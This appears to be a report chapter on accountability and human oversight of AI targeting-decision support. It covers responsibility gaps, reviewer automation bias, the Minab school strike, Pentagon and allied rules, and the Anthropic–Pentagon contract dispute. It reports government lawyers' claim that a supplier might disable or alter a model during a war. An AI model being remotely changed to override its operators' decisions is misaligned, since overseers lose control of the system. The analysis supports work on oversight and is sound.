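Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who can't foresee the weapon's choices and may have warned the military that it could choose wrongly. It would also be unfair to blame the commanding officer, who doesn't control which targets the weapon picks. The machine can't be held responsible either, because it can't suffer and so nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

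When a decision support system is used, the person who accepts its recommendation could also be held responsible, though Sparrow's list does not include them. Holding them responsible closes the responsibility gap if they can check the target and reject it. If they have only a score of 0.83 and a minute to decide, their approval adds very little control.

The usual reply is that people can be responsible for outcomes they couldn't individually predict. An artillery officer can't predict where each shell will land, but knows roughly how widely shells scatter and is responsible for firing them near a hospital. Similarly, a commander has to know how often a detector flags buses and decide whether that rate is acceptable, even if nobody can predict which bus it will flag. If nobody has measured the rate in the area, whoever decides to rely on the detector there can be blamed for that decision.

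This reply is convincing about commanders, provided they had a real choice and accurate test results. If a supplier concealed the error rate, more of the blame belongs to the supplier. The reply also helps show who is responsible for the pace of an operation. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems in the Iran war mostly did what they were programmed to do, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, one of those officials, said the military was using these systems mainly to produce as many high-value targets as possible. Whoever chose that aim is responsible for it, regardless of how the models made their predictions.

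States are also answerable under Additional Protocol I, which makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The state's liability to a victim's family doesn't depend on finding the labeller or proving what a commander was thinking.

The remaining responsibility gap is mostly in criminal law, where a prosecutor must show one person's guilty state of mind. Ten people who were each slightly careless can cause a disaster without any of them committing a crime. Learned models make this more likely because no one chose the criterion they apply. It can also happen with written rules, especially when a thousand of them interact in ways no author foresaw, or with a database that nobody kept up to date.

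### Blame for the last person in the chain

The opposite worry is that someone will take the blame for faults they couldn't see. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The reviewer and the operator are easy to identify because their names are on the approval and the order, but a dozen people may have chosen the training pictures years earlier.

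It is fairer to blame a reviewer who had a rule trace than one who had only a score, because the trace showed the false premise and the reviewer could have checked it. But a reviewer with 86 seconds per target may not have had time to read the trace, and the person who set that pace deserves more of the blame.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel when they oversee a simulated delivery drone. They analysed the answers of 274 people, who each watched ten videos of a drone getting into trouble, for example in bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and people had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Some people could choose from all six, while for others an AI system had supposedly greyed out unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one. The right action was always available until the final round, when every action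 led to a crash.

People with only one available action felt less morally responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. These feelings did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions. The single option improved safety, since that group chose correctly more often than the others and decided faster. Cutting the choice from six actions to two brought no measurable gain.

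People almost never used their right to reject. Those given one action rejected it 22 times in about 700 decisions, or 3 per cent. Accepting the advice may have been reasonable, because the researchers had made it perfect for nine rounds and refusing to act wouldn't have saved the drone.

The experiment doesn't show that people who felt less responsible held anyone else more responsible. Their ratings of the developer didn't change. The results for the AI are unclear, because the abstract reports no change in its ratings, while the detailed results show a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. If the missing responsibility didn't move to anyone, that would be a gap in how responsible people feel, which is separate from the philosophical question of whether anyone is actually responsible.

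Nobody was in danger in the simulation. The participants had instructions and a trial run, but they weren't experts in oversight and probably had little experience of flying drones. A military reviewer has a rank, legal duties and colleagues who will ask questions afterwards. But a screen that shows one recommended target with "approve" and "reject" buttons resembles the one-action condition enough to be a concern. A reviewer who feels less responsible may also check less carefully, though the experiment didn't measure that.

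Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against adding a pointless second option just to make people feel responsible. In targeting, a meaningful choice would include the option to ask for a new image or delay the strike, and enough time to do either.

### Was the Minab strike a crime?

Lawyers broadly agree that the school was a civilian object. They disagree about whether anyone committed a crime by attacking it.

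Just Security's analysis, published in March 2026 before most of the reporting about Maven, treats the strike as a violation of distinction on its face, because the building was a school at the time. The American good-faith standard could provide a defence only if the mistaken belief was reasonable. Failing to verify the target would be a separate violation. The building could not move, nothing prevented the military from observing it, and commercial satellite images showed its conversion into a school, so it is hard to argue that checking wasn't feasible.

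According to the same analysis, the principal moved children to a prayer room after the first missile, and the second missile hit that room. If someone could see the first impact and still stop the later missiles, the duty of constant care applied to the decision whether to stop them. If planners had programmed all the missiles in advance without reassessing between them, that arrangement also needs a justification.

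Just Security nonetheless doubted that the strike was a war crime under the Rome Statute, which requires intent and knowledge. Even gross negligence wouldn't be enough. Nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school.

The analysis also covers command responsibility, under which a commander can be guilty of crimes committed by subordinates. It uses the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors, which is whether they knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The statute sets a lower bar for military commanders, who can be guilty if they should have known. Applying that lower bar may not change the result, because command responsibility still requires that a subordinate committed a crime.

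The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion in September, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts ruled out a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the base next door before concluding that the school building was the intended point of impact.

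The mission then examined why the United States had aimed at the school. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as saying that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission also reported that civil society organizations it found credible thought the most likely explanation was verification failures, including reliance on outdated intelligence. It concluded that the United States had acted "wilfully", a term it took to include recklessness.

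A precisely aimed missile can be legally indiscriminate. As an article in Lawfare explains, the term includes attacks that aren't directed at a specific military objective, however accurate the weapon. An American lawyer could reply that the missile was directed at what its planners believed was a military objective.

The two analyses differ mainly on the required state of mind. Just Security asked whether someone intended to attack civilians, while the mission asked whether the United States recklessly risked doing so. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a failure to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness.

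CNN reported in July that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, which strengthens the case for recklessness. Just Security had thought command responsibility unlikely without evidence that commanders had received a specific warning. The reported warnings were about the age of the intelligence, but none is known to have identified this building as a school. Going ahead anyway looks more like recklessness than intent to hit a school. CNN's sources are anonymous, and how reckless the decision was depends on details that aren't public, such as how many targets had warnings and who saw them.

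In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. One difficulty is that the mission concluded that "the US" was reckless. That may be enough to hold a state responsible, but a criminal court would have to establish what a particular officer knew.

Others think any accusation is premature. *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026), an article on a Duke University site, objects that critics alleged war crimes while key facts were missing. The title quotes Admiral Cooper, who told lawmakers in May that the investigation was complex and that the building was on an active cruise missile base. His description of the site doesn't refute the evidence that a fence had separated the school from the base for about a decade. The objection is stronger when the accusations are against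 individuals, since hardly anyone outside the military knows who approved the target or what they saw. But the Pentagon holds most of the missing facts and could publish some of them.

### Accountability so far

Customary law requires states to investigate credible allegations of war crimes by their own forces, and the Pentagon's law of war manual requires it to investigate alleged violations. On 13 March Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that Central Command had appointed an officer to investigate Minab. According to a second Just Security article, this is an AR 15-6 inquiry, named after an Army regulation. Such an inquiry is an administrative procedure that can establish facts and recommend action but can't convict anyone.

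The findings then remained with a military command for months, according to Cohen. In July, members of Congress called on the Pentagon to release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still hadn't released them in late November. As far as is publicly known, the military hasn't charged or disciplined anyone.

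The White House rejected the UN mission's report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because it considered the Human Rights Council biased against the United States. Neither response addressed the evidence about the school. The mission would be hard to dismiss as an ally of Iran, because the same report accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity, including killings. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) describes those killings as taking place in every province. The mission's report isn't legally binding, but prosecutors could use the evidence later.

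David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, EconoTimes reported. That is very likely true, but it doesn't establish what the person knew or whether they had a fair chance to find the mistake.

Just Security considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, a more realistic charge than a war crime. Prosecutors would have to show that a person had a duty, such as keeping a target record current, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

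Article 92 applies only to uniformed service members, according to Just Security. It wouldn't cover a civilian analyst who left the old entry in place, a contractor who built the software, or Hegseth, who cut the civilian-harm teams. The Lawfare article argues that the investigation should also consider whether those cuts helped make the attack possible. If prosecutors use only Article 92, the easiest people to charge may be officers who had the least say over the data, the staffing and the number of targets. A log showing what warnings were given before the strike, who received them and who decided to continue would help prevent that.

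## What official rules require of decision support

Whether anyone has to keep such a log depends partly on how official rules classify the software. The Pentagon's main policy on machines and the use of force, Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or gives commanders ranked courses of action. Maven's work in the war with Iran therefore fell outside the directive.

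### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate" has never been clearly defined.

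The directive also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets an operator has selected. These weapons may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them. A detector inside a missile launcher is therefore subject to the directive, but the same detector running on an analyst's computer is not, even if the analyst phones the results to the launcher's crew.

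The directive's definitions don't depend on how engineers made the software, so they cover hand-written engagement logic like Patriot's as well as neural networks. But its testing rules require testers to evaluate a weapon again if machine learning changes how it operates. The directive doesn't require this for a retrained model that only gives advice.

The narrow scope is defensible because an officer still makes the decision, and senior officials couldn't review every map and spreadsheet that influences one. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways think decision support has escaped scrutiny because of a flawed presumption that it preserves the human role. Whether it does depends on how much time the reviewer has and what sources they can consult, and the directive sets no minimum for either when the software is advisory.

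### The AI principles and the 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's AI principles have a much wider scope. Since February 2020, the department has required its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, whether or not it is used in combat. The principles cover both Maven and a program that predicts aircraft repairs.

The same principles apply to written rules and learned models, but some are harder to meet with a learned model. "Traceable" means that staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation, which takes more record-keeping for a detector than for a rule base. The principles include no error rates or deadlines. A 2022 implementation plan and a 2023 toolkit put them into practice, but Lugo and Davis class both as supplementary guidance.

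Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 didn't repeal the principles, but its priority is speed. One of its lead projects develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The strategy also requires the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

In practice, that deadline affects only learned models, because nobody publicly releases new versions of military rule bases every few months. It also leaves little time for testing. To complete the 3,000 failure-free trials that support a failure rate under 0.1 per cent, testers would have to run 100 a day, with no time to fix any faults they found.

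Congress had asked for more evaluation a month earlier. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, many promoting faster adoption. Others require the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, and to set up a committee of senior officials to make policy on the risks of advanced AI. The framework could apply to a model that only gives advice, which would be an improvement on Directive 3000.09. But it wouldn't necessarily cover the target database or the written ranking rules used with the model, and the strike on the Minab school resulted from a database error.

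### Maven becomes permanent

In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a programme of record, its term for a project with an established place in the budget. The deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, also moved Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Chief Digital and AI Office, now the Super Intelligence Office. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article by Brian Hudson, explains that the new status should secure Maven's funding and spread the system across the military. The decision came within weeks of the Minab strike, which the military was still investigating.

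Maven is a programme of record, so Congress can question its budget and an office has to answer those questions. But that status sets no limit on Maven's error rate, and it makes the system harder to replace.

Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule", modelled on the software engineering practice of halting new releases once a service has failed too often. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, use of the system in comparable missions would stop until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals. The Pentagon would also have to explain publicly what part the system had played.

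The review and the public account would both have helped after Minab. Suspending Maven might not have helped, because the old entry would still have been in the database. A better rule would suspend whatever the evidence suggested was at fault, such as every target record that nobody had reviewed for five years. Commanders would object to losing targets during a war, but if the rule let them decide when to apply it, they could bypass it as they reportedly bypassed the alerts in February.

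### Britain and NATO

British rules apply directly to advisory software. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, set out principles for all military AI. One is that people who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role. In November 2024 the ministry followed the policy with JSP 936, a directive that covers more than weapons and requires teams to assess an AI system's risks and name people responsible for managing them.

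Britain defines AI broadly, as machines doing tasks that normally need human intelligence, with an emphasis on those that learn from data. A targeting aid built on hand-written rules could qualify, but a team might decide it was ordinary software and skip the extra checks for AI.

NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024. One of them calls for AI to be explainable and traceable. The principles apply to decision support, but they are commitments between governments. Each member remains responsible for its own forces, and NATO has no inspectors who can stop a member from using a system that nobody can explain.

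*Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper by Scherrenburg from a NATO-affiliated command and control centre, covers both kinds of software more directly, though it isn't alliance policy. It describes rule-based aids that may trigger an action once every indicator is green. Scherrenburg warns of circumstances outside the written parameters or a model's training. Basing a rule on such circumstances is sensible because it calls for human judgement in unfamiliar cases, whichever method the developers used. The European Union's AI Act can't provide such a rule because it exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes.

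### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The article binds Britain but not the United States, though Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews of weapons. Only a small number of countries are publicly known to have regular review procedures.

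The protocol doesn't define "means or method of warfare", so lawyers disagree about whether the term covers decision aids. Klonowska argued in a 2022 article that states should review some of them. An army that adopts a program to score everyone in a city and send the names of the highest scorers to a strike team has arguably adopted a new method of choosing whom to attack. The lawyers who reviewed the missile years earlier can't have considered who would be on that list. A review before purchase may also be lawyers' only chance to ask about the training labels when no strike is waiting on the answer.

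The case against reviewing decision support as a weapon is that a recommendation doesn't injure anyone. Armies have long used maps, binoculars and intelligence reports to choose targets, and nobody reviews those as weapons. Reviewers also usually ask whether the law would prohibit a weapon's use, and that question fits advice badly because an officer can lawfully read a poor recommendation and reject it. Opponents can add that commanders already have a duty to verify targets and might check less if a system had a certificate.

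The objection about maps applies to reviewing everything that informs an attack, but not to reviewing software that names targets or estimates civilian deaths. A state could limit review to such software without settling what "method of warfare" means, and the review would cover both TATR and Lavender. Lawyers could read TATR's rule on political limits and object to its wording, but to review Lavender they would need the labelling instructions, the error rates and the threshold.

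States generally accept that a significant change to a weapon calls for a new review. Lawyers can read an edit to a single rule, but retraining can change any of a model's scores, which is a reason to treat every retrained version as new. On Maven's 90-day cycles, though, lawyers would have to approve four versions of every model each year, and they would probably sign off on most of them without examining them.

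Lawyers could instead approve a model subject to conditions and let testers check each version against them. Suppose one condition is that the model wrongly flags fewer than 0.5 per cent of civilian vehicles. If a version makes no mistakes on 600 civilian vehicles, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it meets the condition. But that test is too harsh, because a good version with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would have a 45 per cent chance of failing. A test that uses 1,600 civilian vehicles and allows up to three mistakes is about as strict on bad versions, and the good version would fail it only about 8 per cent of the time.

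The conditions would have to include the threshold and the place of use. A commander who lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 may add hundreds of civilian vehicles to a list without changing the model. If only new versions of the model trigger a review, this change would not trigger one.

### International talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The draft text concerns weapons that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. If a person approves each target, the system is generally outside the draft, even when the approval takes only a few seconds. The talks work by consensus, so any state that relies on targeting software can block a wider definition.

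The UN General Assembly began a separate process in December 2024 with a resolution on AI in the military domain, which 159 states supported and only Russia and North Korea opposed. In it, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on uses other than autonomous weapons, which include decision support. But the resolution isn't binding, and the next step was only a set of informal exchanges in June 2026.

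Human Rights Watch warned in *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), a statement for those exchanges, that states might come to treat "probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment". It listed automation bias and the opacity of machine learning among the causes. Its concern about probabilities would also apply to a hand-written program that calculates expected civilian deaths, since a planner can mistake that number for a legal judgement just as easily.

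Support has fallen at the third forum, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM):

| Summit | Document | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | 61 states, including the United States but not China |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to action | 35 of the 85 states present, without the United States or China |

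All three documents are voluntary and cover military AI in general, including decision support. Countries including Britain, France and Germany have endorsed the latest one, but the two countries with the largest military AI programmes have not.

### Pending American legislation

Bills in Congress could have more effect than any of these declarations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning. According to the article, the draft covers systems that "support or materially influence" planning, target development, the choice of munitions and recommendations to attack. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change".

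That wording would probably include Maven. Because it describes what the software does, it could also include software that follows written rules, unless the Pentagon then limited the revised directive to "AI" and defined the term to exclude such software.

The Senate committee's version would write the directive's existing review into law. Small Wars Journal (2026) attributes this to a provision by Senator Mark Kelly and quotes an academic who thinks Congress is worried about autonomous systems killing civilians "without any clear human decision-maker". That description doesn't fit Minab, where a person approved the target.

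Still, the Senate draft has some useful requirements for the systems it covers. Operators must be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system must keep records of target selection data and logic. For a rule-based program, the logic is the rule trace. For a machine-learning detector, it could mean the exact parameters and training data, or just a line reading "0.83, above threshold". A supplier would prefer the second, so the Pentagon would have to define "logic" before the records were much use to investigators.

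Both committees also want Congress to hear about failures. The Senate draft includes a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House draft includes a reporting system for incidents and vulnerabilities. Clark called that system one of the most disruptive parts of the bill in *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, published by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Reports of near misses would be particularly valuable. If analysts remove a school from a strike list the night before an attack, nobody dies and nobody outside the headquarters learns of the error, but the same database may contain similar errors.

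The Senate draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI and assigns much of the checking to the operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, which is a form of decision support.

*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that the senators' proposals leave important gaps in the protection of civilians. One problem is that, according to Responsible Statecraft, Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive its limits on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances", which would probably include a war.

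Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, now thinks Congress should legislate instead of relying on a Pentagon policy. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, favours a general law that leaves the military room to adapt. A defense secretary can't rewrite a law with a memo, but a detailed law about today's models could be out of date before Congress returned to it.

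Witnesses at the hearing on 16 September doubted that human approval was enough, but the hearing itself changed no rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Negotiators often rewrite or drop committee language, so the two drafts are evidence of what each committee wanted, not of what the Pentagon will have to do.

### The supplier's terms

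When a government owns its rule base, its staff decide what the program may do and when it changes. With a commercial language model, the supplier has much of that control. The contract may forbid certain uses, and training may make the model refuse some requests. An officer can't remove those refusals by deleting a line, as a targeteer could with TATR's policy file.

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three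 days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the following week Hegseth designated its products a supply chain risk. The department then ordered them removed within 180 days.

The Pentagon held that the law should set the limits on military operations and that a private company shouldn't add its own. It also said it didn't want to use Claude in either of the ways Anthropic feared, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*. Anthropic replied that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and it wanted wording that would still hold if the Pentagon changed its mind. It regarded the designation as punishment for refusing.

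In March, government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war if it thought the military had crossed the company's limits. Anthropic answered that it could not, because it had no access to the copies on classified networks and the government had to approve every update.

Two courts then reached different results, because the department had used two separate legal powers:

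| | Federal court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Struck down one designation | Upheld the other, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | Unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, without the process the Constitution requires | "Ample support" for finding a security risk under a 2018 procurement law |
| Practical effect | The Pentagon may stop buying Claude but may not punish Anthropic more widely | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work on them |

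The courts also disagreed about the danger. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, found no meaningful threat to national security. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided on the request when Morse wrote on 20 November.

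Little of the dispute concerned decision support. Anthropic's limit on weapons had much the same boundary as Directive 3000.09. The military could use Claude to summarize intelligence or rank targets without breaking that limit, as long as a person approved each strike. In March, the military was still using Claude daily in the war with Iran.

Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford professor of digital ethics, told Channel 4 News that neither Amodei nor the Pentagon should set moral boundaries, because that is the job of international humanitarian law. She is right that a company's terms are a poor substitute. A supplier can change them for commercial reasons, and OpenAI's quick arrival as a replacement suggested that a competitor can offer looser ones. But the law doesn't specify how accurate a targeting model must be or how much time a reviewer must have, so a contract for "any lawful use" leaves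 both to the military's own policy.

That wording also doesn't settle who controls updates. The Pentagon could require suppliers to give notice of changes, keep old versions available and let it rerun its tests before switching. But staying on an old version means going without the supplier's corrections, and it conflicts with the January strategy, which calls for new models within 30 days. The faster the Pentagon adopts each release, the more its software's behaviour depends on choices a company made in training. Even if officials have to approve every update, they can't tell what it changes by reading the new parameters.
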